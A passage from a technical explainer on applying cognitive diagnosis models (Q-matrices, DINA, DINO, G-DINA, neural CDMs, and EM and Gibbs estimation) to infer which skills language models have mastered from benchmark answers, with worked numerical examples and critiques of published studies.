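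Such a rule would easily add a skill to many questions if the skill mostly separates strong language models from weak ones, because strong models do better on nearly everything. "Solve Equations" was added to 14 of the 45 problems. Many of them do involve solving equations, so the additions may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the skill with that name were actually a measure of general strength.

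In simulations, Liu and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the entries in a known Q-matrix with coin flips, and with 1,000 or more test takers the algorithm recovered at least 98% of the rows. But the simulated answers came from the same response model that the algorithm assumes, with slipping rates of 20% or 30%. On the real data the average slipping rate was 47%, so a language model with every skill listed for an item would still miss it nearly half the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, but skills missing from the Q-matrix would have the same effect, as in the mistake about item 3 at the start of this section.

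Human review could catch the worst changes, such as listing game theory as a skill for the arithmetic series question. Effatpanah and colleagues also ran a statistical check on a Q-matrix, for a school mathematics test, and took each suggested change to content experts, who rejected most of them as unjustifiable, especially the deletions. The experts accepted a few additions, such as the skill of handling larger numbers on one item and its equivalents in other booklets.

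### Items that need one skill alone

Some Q-matrices cannot work, however many language models take the test. Here is one with three items:

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the all-or-nothing rule holds, a test taker without all the required skills can only guess. Every item needs A, so a language model with neither skill and one with only B both have a 20% chance of answering each item correctly. Their answers therefore cannot distinguish profile (0, 0) from profile (0, 1). The analyst can estimate how many language models have one of these two profiles, but not how many have each. Adding a thousand more items like item 3 would not help, but adding items that need only B would.

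A Q-matrix is called complete if it can distinguish all the profiles. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) explains that, under the all-or-nothing rule, completeness requires each skill to have at least one item that needs only that skill. Identifiability requires completeness and at least three items that need each skill. The original toy test is complete, since items 1 and 2 each need a single skill, but it fails the second condition because only two items need each skill.

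*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves what goes wrong when a skill, say C, appears in only one item and that item needs nothing else. Suppose that half the language models have C and answer the item correctly 90% of the time, while the rest guess correctly 20% of the time. The overall success rate is

$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2=0.55.$$

The proportion correct would also be 0.55 if about 58% had the skill and those with it answered correctly only 80% of the time. The other items cannot show which explanation is right, even if C is more common among language models that have skill A. The analyst could still raise the share with C and lower the success rate of models with C, separately for models with and without A, without changing any predicted frequency.

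Meeting both conditions does not guarantee identifiability, but an analyst can check them in minutes by counting. FinCDM's rule of three single-concept questions per concept satisfies them if the annotators followed it strictly. Liu and colleagues' first draft does too, with one skill per problem and at least ten problems per skill. The algorithm's revisions can undo this, because adding a skill to a single-skill problem leaves one fewer such problem, so the analyst should repeat the count on the final table.

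The need for single-skill items depends on the all-or-nothing rule. If having B alone raised the chance of success on item 2, responses to that item could distinguish the profiles (0, 0) and (0, 1). But a skill that no item requires cannot be measured under any response model. Arda and colleagues' first table had ten empty columns, one for each such skill, because it used only the main skill of each question. When they used each question's full list of skills, no column was empty.

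### Benchmarks built for another purpose

Fitting a CDM to a test designed to produce one total score is called retrofitting. Effatpanah and colleagues explain why retrofitting often gives disappointing results in education. Developers of ordinary tests try to make the total reliable, so they prefer items that correlate with the total and drop those that seem to measure something else. This removes some of the differences that a CDM is meant to detect. The analyst also has to infer which skills each item requires after the test has been built, and may get them wrong.

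Benchmark builders rarely select items this strictly, so their questions may preserve more variety, but the coverage of skills is largely accidental. Kuang and colleagues showed this by labelling 101 accounting questions from FinEval, an existing Chinese financial benchmark, with their 70 concepts. Thirteen of the questions concerned commercial law, and the full set covered only 38 concepts, so no response model can diagnose the other 32 from those answers.

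Pooling benchmarks covers more skills, but when only one benchmark tests a skill, the effect of the skill can be hard to separate from the effect of the benchmark. Thirty of Arda and colleagues' 100 skills appear in only one of the five benchmarks, and 13 of those appear only in IFEval, which tests instruction following. If a model gets a low estimate for one of those 13, it could be weak in that skill, or the estimate could reflect something else about IFEval, such as how it scores answers.

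The alternative is to start from the skills and write items for them. Effatpanah and colleagues studied a mathematics test that 5,336 third-graders took in Luxembourg. Its developers generated the items with code that let them specify in advance which skills each item required, from simple addition to units of measurement. Even this test was not purely diagnostic, because the developers first removed items that fitted a single ability scale poorly, which also causes problems in retrofitting.

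A purpose-built test should be easier to create for language models than for people, because models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The test could include dozens of single-skill items for every skill, along with harder items that combine skills. But strong language models may answer almost all the single-skill items correctly, which would make those items uninformative.

### Grading demands instead of marking yes or no

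A Q-matrix treats a one-step equation and a system of five equations alike if both need "Solve Equations". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace the matrix's zeros and ones with levels. In their method, ADeLe, GPT-4o uses written rubrics to rate each item's demands on scales such as verbal comprehension and attention. Further scales cover features that can affect the score for other reasons, such as how hard the answer is to guess.

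Analysts can then see how a language model's success changes as a demand increases. The resulting profile uses only that language model's answers, so it does not depend on which others are in the sample. A CDM instead estimates item probabilities from the whole response matrix, so a different selection of language models could change every language model's profile.

The ratings can also reveal demands that a benchmark's builders did not intend, which Zhou and colleagues found benchmarks often include. Using levels still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the scales and write the rubrics, and a rater can overlook a demand just as a tagger can overlook a skill. Zhou and colleagues describe all such classifications as "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them.

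## Choosing how skills combine to produce an answer

A Q-matrix lists the skills an item requires but not how they combine. The calculations so far have assumed that on item 3 of the toy test, which requires A and B, having only one of the skills is no better than having neither. If either skill were enough, a language model with only A would get item 3 right 90% of the time. Language model U got only item 1 right, so under this assumption the analyst would conclude that it has neither skill, as they did when the Q-matrix left skill B out of item 3.

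### All the skills, or any one of them

The all-or-nothing rule is called DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". Let $\alpha_{ik}$ be 1 if language model $i$ has skill $k$ and 0 if it does not, and let $q_{jk}$ be the Q-matrix entry for item $j$. The deterministic part is the ideal response, the score the language model would get if it never guessed or slipped:

$$\eta_{ij}=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}^{q_{jk}}.$$

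A missing skill that the item requires makes the whole product 0. Skills that the item does not require contribute a factor of 1 and so have no effect. The noisy part adds a guessing rate $g_j$ and a slipping rate $s_j$:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=(1-s_j)^{\eta_{ij}}\,g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}.$$

DINO replaces "and" with "or". Its ideal response is 1 if the language model has at least one of the required skills:

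$$\eta_{ij}=1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\alpha_{ik})^{q_{jk}}.$$

The second formula stays the same, so both models have two free parameters per item. Templin and Henson introduced DINO in 2006 for measuring psychological disorders, where any one of several conditions may produce the same symptom. A comparable benchmark item would be a geometry problem that a language model can solve with either coordinates or trigonometry.

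With guessing at 0.2 and slipping at 0.1, a language model with only one of the two skills has a 0.2 chance of getting item 3 right under DINA and a 0.9 chance under DINO. DINA and DINO give the same probability when the language model has both skills or neither, and also on every item that requires only one skill, because having any of the required skills then means having all of them. The choice therefore hardly matters for Kuang and colleagues' financial questions, if each really tests a single concept.

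Liu and colleagues chose DINA for their MATH problems because multi-step problems often require several skills jointly. DINA assumes that a problem requires every skill the Q-matrix lists for it, which is a severe assumption when the list is long. Their algorithm listed seven skills for the determinant problem, which allows 128 combinations. Under DINA, the 127 combinations missing at least one skill all have the same chance of success, so a language model with six of the seven skills is no more likely to succeed than one with none.

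### Main effects and interactions

G-DINA, the generalized DINA model, lets each skill, and each combination of skills, have its own effect. For an item that requires A and B, the formula is

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\beta_{j0}+\beta_{jA}\alpha_{iA}+\beta_{jB}\alpha_{iB}+\beta_{jAB}\,\alpha_{iA}\alpha_{iB}.$$

The first term, the baseline, is the chance of success with neither skill. The next two are main effects, the gains from having A alone or B alone. The last is an interaction, the extra gain or loss from having both. Suppose item 3 has a baseline of 0.2, main effects of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, and an interaction of 0.2. The chance of success is 0.4 with A alone, 0.5 with B alone, and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 with both.

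Items with more skills have a term for every pair, every triple and so on, which makes $2^n$ free parameters for an item with $n$ skills. The determinant problem would need 128. Dropping all the interactions leaves an additive model with $n+1$ parameters. The four versions of item 3 look like this, with effects of 0.3 and 0.4 as an example for the additive model:

| Response model | Free parameters with $n$ skills | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
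|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| DINO | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Additive | $n+1$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| G-DINA | $2^n$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

DINA and DINO are special cases of G-DINA. For item 3, setting both main effects to 0 and the interaction to 0.7 gives DINA. Setting both main effects to 0.7 and the interaction to −0.7 gives DINO, because the second skill adds nothing once the first is present.

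The log-linear CDM (Henson, Templin and Willse, 2009) uses the same kind of sum for the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, instead of the probability. When every interaction is included, both forms can describe the same probabilities, and only the coefficients differ. On the log-odds scale, the G-DINA probabilities for item 3 give a baseline of −1.39, main effects of 0.98 and 1.39, and an interaction of 1.22. *The Generalized DINA Model Framework* (de la Torre, 2011) shows that the full G-DINA model is equivalent to other general models of this kind.

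The equivalence ends when the analyst drops the interactions. Suppose the chance of success is still 0.2 with neither skill, 0.4 with A alone and 0.5 with B alone. For a language model with both skills, adding the gains in probability predicts 0.7, adding the gains in log-odds predicts 0.73, and multiplying the chance of success by 2 for A and 2.5 for B predicts 1.0. Whether two skills "interact" therefore depends on the scale, and an analyst who reports an interaction should name the scale.

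### Two items that follow different rules

Psychometricians call an item conjunctive if it requires all its skills together, and compensatory if one skill can make up for the lack of another. Arda and colleagues give an example of each from the items they held out when fitting their response model. The conjunctive one is a BIG-Bench Hard problem about people trading books, which requires keeping track of both the events and the objects. The compensatory one comes from IFEval and involves a word limit and a dialogue in Urdu. They grouped the language models by estimated mastery and computed the accuracy of each group:

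| Item | Both skills | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book trading (events, trades) | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IFEval (word count, Urdu) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Using the same rule for every item would describe these items badly. DINA would assign the same accuracy to language models with only the word-count skill and those with neither skill, but the actual accuracies are 0.97 and 0.12. DINO would assign the same accuracy to language models with one book-trading skill and those with both, but the actual accuracies are 0.33 or 0.22 with one skill, depending on which, and 0.74 with both.

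Neither item is a clean example of its type, though. On the book-trading problem, DINA predicts equal accuracy for the three groups that lack a skill, but their accuracy ranges from 0.10 to 0.33. Placing some language models in the wrong group could explain the difference. Suppose a strict DINA item has a success rate of 0.74 for models with both skills and 0.10 for all others. If 36% of the first-only group had both skills, that group's accuracy would be 0.33. For the second-only group, 19% would be enough to produce its observed accuracy. The figures also fit a different rule, in which the first skill multiplies the chance of success by 3.3 and the second by 2.2. Starting from 0.10, this rule predicts 0.73 for models with both skills, close to the observed 0.74, with no interaction on the multiplicative scale.

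Accuracy on the IFEval item depends almost entirely on the word-count skill, although Arda and colleagues say that either skill suffices. Accuracy is 0.97 for language models with only the word-count skill and 0.42 for those with only the Urdu skill. Perhaps the scoring program checks the length of the answer and not the quality of the Urdu, in which case the Urdu entry in the Q-matrix is a mistake. Among models that lack the word-count skill, those with the Urdu skill are more accurate, but that could be because they are stronger overall. The small drop from 0.97 to 0.93 for models with both skills may be chance.

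These are two of 9,523 items, so they show that different rules can occur within one collection of benchmarks, but not how common each rule is.

### Degrees of mastery

Arda and colleagues did not choose a rule for each item. They used a neural CDM, a type of response model that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced for school data in *Neural Cognitive Diagnosis for Intelligent Education Systems*. It replaces yes/no mastery with a number between 0 and 1 for each skill, and a small neural network learns from the data how the skills combine. For each language model and item, the first step is

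$$\mathbf{x}_{ij}=a_j\,(\boldsymbol{\theta}_i-\mathbf{d}_j)\odot\mathbf{q}_j .$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$ is the language model's list of mastery values, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the item's difficulty on each skill, $a_j$ is its discrimination, and $\mathbf{q}_j$ is its row of the Q-matrix. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so multiplying by $\mathbf{q}_j$ makes $\mathbf{x}$ zero for every skill the item does not require. If a language model has mastery 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, every difficulty is 0.5, and every discrimination is 1, then $\mathbf{x}$ is (0.4, −0.3) on item 3 and (0.4, 0) on item 1, which needs only A.

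The second step passes these numbers through a network $f$ with three layers:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(f(\mathbf{x}_{ij})\big).$$

Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an S-shaped curve to the results. An ordinary network could learn negative weights, so that a higher value for "geometry" lowered the chance of solving a geometry problem and no longer meant mastery. Wang and colleagues therefore require every weight to be positive, and Arda and colleagues replace any negative weight with zero.

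By the chain rule, the effect of a small increase in one mastery value is a sum over all the routes from that value to the output. Each route contributes the product of the discrimination, the weights along the route and the slopes of the S-shaped curves. None of these factors can be negative, so a gain in mastery never lowers the predicted chance of success. When Wang and colleagues removed the restriction, students with higher estimated mastery of a concept did better on questions about it much less consistently.

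The network can imitate both "and" and "or", partly through the difficulty parameters. For example, a very simple network might add up the entries of $\mathbf{x}$ and predict a right answer when the sum is above zero. If an item has discrimination 1 and a difficulty of 0.75 on each of two skills, a language model with full mastery of one skill and none of the other gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and fails, while one with full mastery of both gets 0.5 and succeeds. At a difficulty of 0.25, either skill is enough. Because a hard item and a conjunctive one can have similar fitted parameters, an analyst has to compute an item's predictions for different mastery profiles to find its rule. Arda and colleagues' version also predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the question. This lets it handle new questions, but it can only give two items different rules if their texts differ in a way the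 response model has learned to use.

Wang and colleagues tested their model on data from high-school mathematics exams. Its AUC was 0.820, against 0.813 for multidimensional IRT, 0.795 for IRT with a single ability, and 0.686 for DINA. DINA did worse even than single-ability IRT, which does not model separate skills. But the students had answered only about two questions per concept on average, which is very little evidence for the hundreds of yes/no decisions DINA makes about each student. Language models can answer far more questions per skill, so DINA's disadvantage could be smaller for them.

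Multidimensional IRT is a simpler way to get degrees of mastery. A Q-matrix can restrict it so that each item depends only on the abilities it requires:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_{jk}a_{jk}\theta_{ik}-b_j\Big).$$

This model has one discrimination for each of the $n$ required skills and one overall difficulty, so it has $n+1$ free parameters. It is fully compensatory, because a high enough value on one skill can offset any shortfall on another. If the two discriminations are equal, a language model with abilities of 2 in algebra and −2 in geometry has the same chance of solving a problem that requires both skills as one with 0 in each. This is implausible if the problem can't be started without geometry.

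*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as multidimensional IRT with a Q-matrix, used to estimate 35 mathematical abilities for 41 language models. However, the response model it fits is a neural CDM with non-negative weights, so it need not follow the straight sum above. Its hidden layers have 256, 1,024 and 128 units, which implies about 400,000 weights. The 41 language models supply only 20,500 answers on MATH500, one of the three benchmarks, whereas Arda and colleagues had 36 million answers for a response model with 640,000 parameters. The response model in *Beyond Scores* predicted answers to unseen questions well, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.89 within benchmarks, but many different sets of weights could probably fit so few answers about equally well.

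### Distance to an ideal pattern

An analyst with very few language models can avoid estimating item probabilities by using nonparametric methods, which *Bridging Parametric and Nonparametric Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Ma, de la Torre and Xu, 2020) reviews. The simplest, which Chiu and Douglas proposed in 2013, finds the ideal pattern of answers for every mastery profile and assigns each test taker to the profile whose pattern is closest to their actual answers. Closeness is measured by the Hamming distance, the number of items on which two patterns differ.

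On the toy test, the DINA ideal patterns are 000 for neither skill, 100 for A only, 010 for B only and 111 for both. U's answers match the pattern for A only exactly. If a language model got items 1 and 2 right and item 3 wrong, its pattern would be 110, which differs by one answer from three of the four ideal patterns. Such ties are less common on longer tests.

This method can diagnose even a single language model, but it gives lucky guesses and slips equal weight. The proof that it finds the right profiles on long tests under DINA also requires guessing and slipping rates below one half. Liu and colleagues found an average slipping rate of 47% on their MATH problems, so many of those problems probably break that condition.

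A more general version lets the ideal response be a fraction for language models that have some but not all of the required skills. The fraction is the average score on the item among the language models currently assigned to the same skill profile, and the method alternates between updating these averages and reassigning language models to profiles. The ideal response stays at 1 for profiles with all the required skills and at 0 for profiles with none of them.

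Ma and colleagues found a problem with those fixed values. Suppose a test taker has none of an item's skills and a 20% chance of guessing correctly, while test takers in another group succeed 30% of the time. The test taker's expected squared distance from the correct ideal response of 0 is 0.2. The expected squared distance from the other group's average of 0.3 is 0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.17, so the wrong profile is closer on average for this item. If enough items are like this, the method can choose the wrong profile no matter how long the test is. *Consistency Theory of General Nonparametric Classification Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Cui, Liu and Xu, 2023) has since proved that the general method is consistent under weaker conditions than earlier proofs required.

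Ma and colleagues also compared methods on simulated tests with 30 to 500 test takers, and no method was best in every condition. The simple distance method was usually the most accurate when the answers followed DINA and the skills were unrelated or moderately correlated. It did poorly when the answers followed G-DINA. It also did poorly with 200 or more test takers and skills that correlated at 0.8, because it doesn't account for how common each profile is. A good method should use this information when skills correlate strongly, since most test takers then have nearly all of the skills or nearly none. Language models probably resemble this case, which makes the simple method less suitable for large leaderboards.

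### FinCDM's factorisation

Kuang and colleagues took another route for the 30 language models, most of them general-purpose, that they tested on financial questions. They describe each question by a list of non-negative numbers $\mathbf{e}_j$ and each language model by a list $\mathbf{u}_i$ of the same length, and they state that the chance of a right answer is

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\mathbf{e}_j^{\top}\mathbf{u}_i).$$

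This formula cannot be right for their data. A sum of products of non-negative numbers is never below zero, and the logistic function of zero is one half. Every language model would therefore have at least a 50% chance of getting any given question right, but Falcon-7B got only 10% of the CPA questions right.

The method they fitted is different. With $X$ arranged so that questions are rows and language models are columns, it looks for non-negative tables $E$, $U$ and $V$ such that

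$$X\approx EU,\qquad Q\approx EV,$$

and minimises the squared errors plus penalties on large values. There is no logistic function in this objective or in the update rules. The product $EU$ is itself the predicted score, so predictions can be close to 0, but they can also exceed 1. Under this method a strength can always make up for a weakness, because contributions from different hidden factors simply add up.

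Mastery is the product $F=U^{\top}V$, and Kuang and colleagues count a concept as mastered when its value is above 0.9. They call this value a probability, but the formula allows it to exceed 1. Its scale is also partly arbitrary. If the analyst doubles every number in $E$ and halves those in $U$ and $V$, both approximations stay as good, but every mastery value falls to a quarter. Only the penalties rule out such changes, so the number of "mastered" concepts depends on the penalty strength the analyst chooses. Comparing two language models on the same concept is safer than applying the 0.9 threshold.

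Kuang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.938 for this method, compared with 0.714 for a neural CDM and 0.747 for one based on a graph of concepts. They calculated the 0.938 by comparing $EU$ with the observed response matrix, so it measures how well the method reproduces those answers, which is easier than predicting new ones. With 30 hidden factors, one for each language model, a factorisation without penalties or a Q-matrix could reproduce any set of answers perfectly.

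### Which model to use, and signs of a bad fit

The number of language models limits how much detail an analyst can estimate. G-DINA divides test takers into eight groups for a three-skill item, so 30 language models would average fewer than four per group. The standard error of a success rate near one half would then be about 0.25. DINA or a distance method is more realistic with so few language models. Li, Zhang and colleagues made a similar choice in *Leveraging Psychometric Modeling for Enhancing Programming Skill Assessments*. With about 180 students and 21 coding tasks, they used the two-parameter DINA formula and merged seven programming skills into four.

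With thousands of language models, G-DINA is feasible for items that require two or three skills, although some groups will still be small. If 2% of 2,765 language models have skill B but not skill A, that group has 55 members, and the standard error of its estimated probability of a correct answer is about 0.07, or more if many of them are fine-tunes of the same base model.

The choice also depends on how the analyst will use the profiles. Someone deciding whether to add training data on factoring may want a yes/no answer, which DINA, DINO, G-DINA and the distance methods provide. Degrees of mastery are more useful for choosing between two strong language models that both have the skill. However, Arda and colleagues point out that a neural CDM's mastery value has meaning only relative to item difficulty, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that a language model will answer 80% of a skill's items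 correctly.

DINA is a reasonable starting rule for problems with several necessary steps, and DINO for problems with alternative methods. But task type alone can be misleading, as with the IFEval request that looks conjunctive because it mentions both a word limit and Urdu, but may not be. With enough language models, it is better to fit G-DINA first and then simplify the model for items whose estimated effects allow it.

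Choosing the wrong rule often inflates the estimated guessing or slipping rate. Suppose item 3 really follows DINO and the four mastery profiles are equally common and known. An analyst who fits DINA will combine the three groups that lack at least one skill, whose success rates are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and estimate a guessing rate of 67%, which is implausible for a question without answer options. Fitting DINO to a DINA item instead gives a slipping rate of 57%. A wrong Q-matrix entry can also produce high rates, so high rates alone do not identify the cause.

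A more direct check is to compare each group's actual accuracy with the accuracy the response model predicts. If the three groups that lack one or both book-trading skills were the same size, DINA would predict about 0.22 for all of them. That would be right for the group with only the second skill, 0.11 too low for the group with only the first, and 0.12 too high for the group with neither.

A likelihood ratio test shows whether such differences are larger than chance would produce. The analyst fits the item with both G-DINA and the simpler rule, and the test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. *Two-Step Likelihood Ratio Test for Item-Level Model Comparison in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* applies the test one item at a time, so that different items can follow different rules. For a two-skill item, G-DINA has two more parameters than DINA, and the usual 5% threshold is 5.99.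 With 30 language models in each of the three book-trading groups, and treating the groups as known, the statistic would be 4.9 and the test would not reject DINA. With 100 in each group, it would be 16.4 and the test would reject DINA. On a leaderboard with thousands of entries, the test will reject almost any simple rule, particularly if it counts near-copies as independent. The size of the error in each group is then a better guide than the test result.

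NCME's *GDINA* page describes a free R package for these checks. It fits G-DINA, computes fit statistics for single items and for the whole test, and checks the Q-matrix. The Q-matrix check matters because misfit can come from either the rule or the Q-matrix. For the IFEval item, an analyst could change the rule or remove the Urdu skill. Removing it would leave two predicted success rates, about 0.95 with the word-count skill and 0.27 without it if the groups were equally large. That fits the language models with the word-count skill well, but it hides the difference between 0.42 and 0.12 among those without it.

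## Estimating which skills a language model has mastered

With a Q-matrix and a response model in hand, an analyst can turn a language model's answers into a mastery profile using Bayes' rule. The analyst gives each profile $\alpha$ a prior probability $\pi_\alpha$, multiplies it by the chance that a test taker with that profile would produce the observed answers $x$, and divides by the total over all profiles:

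$$P(\alpha\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\alpha\,P(x\mid\alpha)}{\sum_{\alpha'}\pi_{\alpha'}\,P(x\mid\alpha')}.$$

Language model U from the toy test got item 1 right and items 2 and 3 wrong. The third column below shows the results under DINA with a guessing rate of 0.2, a slipping rate of 0.1 and equal priors for the four profiles. The last column uses a slipping rate of 0.47 instead, the average that Liu and colleagues found on their MATH problems.

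| Mastery profile (A, B) | Chance of U's answers | Posterior | Posterior if slipping is 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.128 | 0.176 | 0.194 |
| (1, 0) | 0.576 | 0.790 | 0.514 |
| (0, 1) | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.114 |
| (1, 1) | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.178 |

The probability that the language model has mastered a skill is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all profiles that include it, which is 0.80 for A and 0.03 for B. An analyst can report these probabilities or the single most likely profile, here (1, 0), but the two methods can give different answers about a skill. If the posterior probabilities were 0.4 for neither skill, 0.3 for A only and 0.3 for both, the most likely profile would lack A, although the probability of mastering A would be 0.6.

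With the higher slipping rate, the probability of mastery falls to 0.69 for A and rises to 0.29 for B. A wrong answer is weak evidence of a missing skill when language models that have the skill fail almost half the time. On an item that needs only one skill, a right answer adds $\ln\frac{1-s}{g}$ to the log-odds of mastery, and a wrong answer adds $\ln\frac{s}{1-g}$. These values are +1.50 and −2.08 with slipping at 0.1, but only +0.97 and −0.53 at 0.47. At the higher rate, the analyst would need about four times as many items to reach the same confidence for a language model that has the skill, and about six times as many for one that lacks it.

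The posterior can also be very sensitive to the prior, as *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) warns. Equal priors imply that the two skills are unrelated, which is unlikely for language models. If 45% of models had both skills, 45% had neither, and 5% had each skill alone, U's probability of having A would drop from 0.80 to 0.36, with slipping still at 0.1, because the right answer on item 1 would more likely be a lucky guess. The prior loses influence as the test gets longer. Another right answer on an item that needs only A would bring the probability back up to 0.72.

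### When the item probabilities are unknown

In a real analysis, the guessing and slipping rates are unknown, and estimating them requires knowing which language models have which skills, which in turn depends on the rates. Analysts usually handle this circularity with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from rough values and alternates between two steps. *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* (de la Torre, 2009) explains the algorithm for DINA.

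The E-step applies Bayes' rule to every language model, as in the table above. The M-step re-estimates the item probabilities, weighting each language model by its posterior probability of having the skill. U counts as 0.80 of a language model with skill A, and V, which got only item 2 right, counts as 0.03. Together they make 0.84 language models with A and 1.16 without it. Only U got item 1 right, so the new success rate on that item is 0.80/0.84 = 0.96 for those with the skill and 0.20/1.16 = 0.17 for those without. One round has therefore lowered the item's slipping rate from 0.1 to 0.04 and its guessing rate from 0.2 to 0.17. The new prior for each profile is its average posterior, which for A only is (0.790 + 0.022)/2 = 0.41.

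Two language models are far too few to estimate anything, but the arithmetic is the same with thousands. The algorithm repeats both steps until the values settle. No round can lower the marginal likelihood,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{\alpha}\pi_\alpha\,P(x_i\mid\alpha),$$

where "marginal" means that the formula sums over every profile a language model might have. The algorithm can still settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so it is worth running it from several starting points. R Documentation's *din* describes a ready-made version of de la Torre's algorithm for DINA and DINO, with a uniform prior over profiles.

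Bayesian versions replace the single best values with random draws, whose spread shows how uncertain the estimates are. *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix in a Bayesian Framework* (2018) first draws a profile for every test taker and then counts lucky guesses and slips. If 100 test takers currently lack the skills for an item and 20 of them got it right, the algorithm draws the item's guessing rate from a Beta(21, 81) distribution, which has a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.04. It also requires $1-s_j>g_j$, so that having the required skills always makes a correct answer more likely. Without this rule, the labels on a skill tested by single-skill items could flip, and "mastery" would then mean lacking the skill.

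### Why EM fails with 28 skills

The E-step computes a posterior for every profile of every language model. With two skills, that is four posteriors per language model, and each further skill doubles the number. Liu and colleagues' 28 skills allow about 268 million profiles, so each round would involve about 742 billion posteriors for 2,765 language models. That is also too few test takers to estimate the shares of so many profiles.

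One response is to work on one skill at a time. *Sequential Gibbs Sampling Algorithm for Cognitive Diagnosis Models with Many Attributes* (2020) randomly draws each skill as present or absent, given the test taker's answers and the current values of all the other skills. Each draw compares only these two possibilities, however many skills there are.

*A Joint MLE Approach to Large-Scale Structured Latent Attribute Analysis* (Gu and Xu, 2020) combines such draws with joint estimation. EM averages over all the profiles a test taker might have. Joint estimation instead estimates each test taker's profile, along with the Q-matrix and the item probabilities, so it doesn't need to estimate the distribution of profiles. The work per round grows in proportion to $K$ instead of $2^K$.

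Statisticians long distrusted joint estimation because, on a test of fixed length, each new test taker adds a profile that must be estimated from a fixed number of answers. Errors in the profiles therefore never average out and can bias the item probabilities. Gu and Xu avoid this by assuming that the number of items grows too. A benchmark with a thousand questions fits that assumption much better than a school test with thirty.

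### Liu and colleagues' algorithm, step by step

Liu and colleagues adapted this approach to language models and added a prior for the Q-matrix taken from the text of the questions. Their algorithm starts with provisional values for the profiles, the Q-matrix and the item probabilities, then repeats four steps.

**1. Sample the mastery profiles.** For each language model and skill, the algorithm adds up the evidence from the items that need the skill, using the same log-odds as above. It skips any item that also needs another skill the language model currently lacks, because under DINA the skill being sampled then doesn't affect the chance of a right answer. If U's current profile is (1, 0), the algorithm uses only item 1 to sample skill A, since item 3 also needs B. U's right answer on item 1 gives log-odds of +1.50, so the algorithm draws "present" with probability 0.82. If it draws "present"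 for A, it uses items 2 and 3 to sample skill B. U's wrong answers on both give log-odds of −4.16, so the algorithm draws "present" for B with probability 0.015.

If the item probabilities and the Q-matrix stayed the same, U would have A in about 80% of the draws and B in about 3%, the same as Bayes' rule gave with equal priors. The formula doesn't account for how common a skill is or how often it occurs with others. This omission usually matters little with dozens of items per skill, but it can change the result for a language model close to the boundary.

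**2. Sample the Q-matrix.** For each item and skill, the algorithm compares how well a 1 and a 0 in that cell fit the answers. The comparison depends only on language models that have all the item's other required skills but lack this one. Suppose item 1 currently requires only skill A, and ten language models have A but lack B. If six of them got the item right, adding B to its requirements lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7. The text-based prior subtracts another 2.2 if the draft did not list B, which leaves a 5% chance of a 1. If only five had got it right, the chance would be 66%. A single answer can therefore change the chance substantially when few language models have the relevant combination of skills.

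**3. Smooth the counts.** For each item, the algorithm counts the language models that now have all the required skills, and how many of them answered correctly. It does the same for the rest. These counts jump around from round to round because the profiles and the Q-matrix are random draws, so the algorithm blends each new count into a running value:

$$N^{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma_t)\,N^{\text{old}}+\gamma_t\,\widetilde N .$$

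Here $\widetilde N$ is the fresh count and $\gamma_t$ is a weight that shrinks over time. If the running count is 800, the fresh count is 900 and the weight is 0.1, the new running count is 810. The weights must shrink fast enough for the noise to fade, but slowly enough that the estimates can still move far from a bad start. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions, and makes the running count the plain average of all the fresh counts so far.

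**4. Update the item probabilities.** This is the M-step of EM with smoothed counts. If 810 language models have the skills an item requires and 430 of them answer it correctly, the success rate is 0.53 and the slipping rate is 0.47.

On the MATH data, one round takes 102,704 random draws, one for each pairing of a skill with a language model or an item. Each draw involves a sum over many answers, but the round still takes far less computation than the 742 billion posteriors EM would need.

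### How accurate the profiles are in simulations

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data, for which they knew the true profiles. They ran it 100 times on each of 64 combinations of settings, with 15 or 30 skills and 1,000 or 2,000 items. With 3,000 test takers, 2,000 items and 30 skills, a run took 6.88 minutes on average.

Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the test. These are the results for 30 skills and 3,000 test takers, with the stronger of the two Q-matrix priors:

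| Guessing and slipping | Items | Single skills correct | Whole profiles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 98.2% | 61.0% |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 99.8% | 94.0% |

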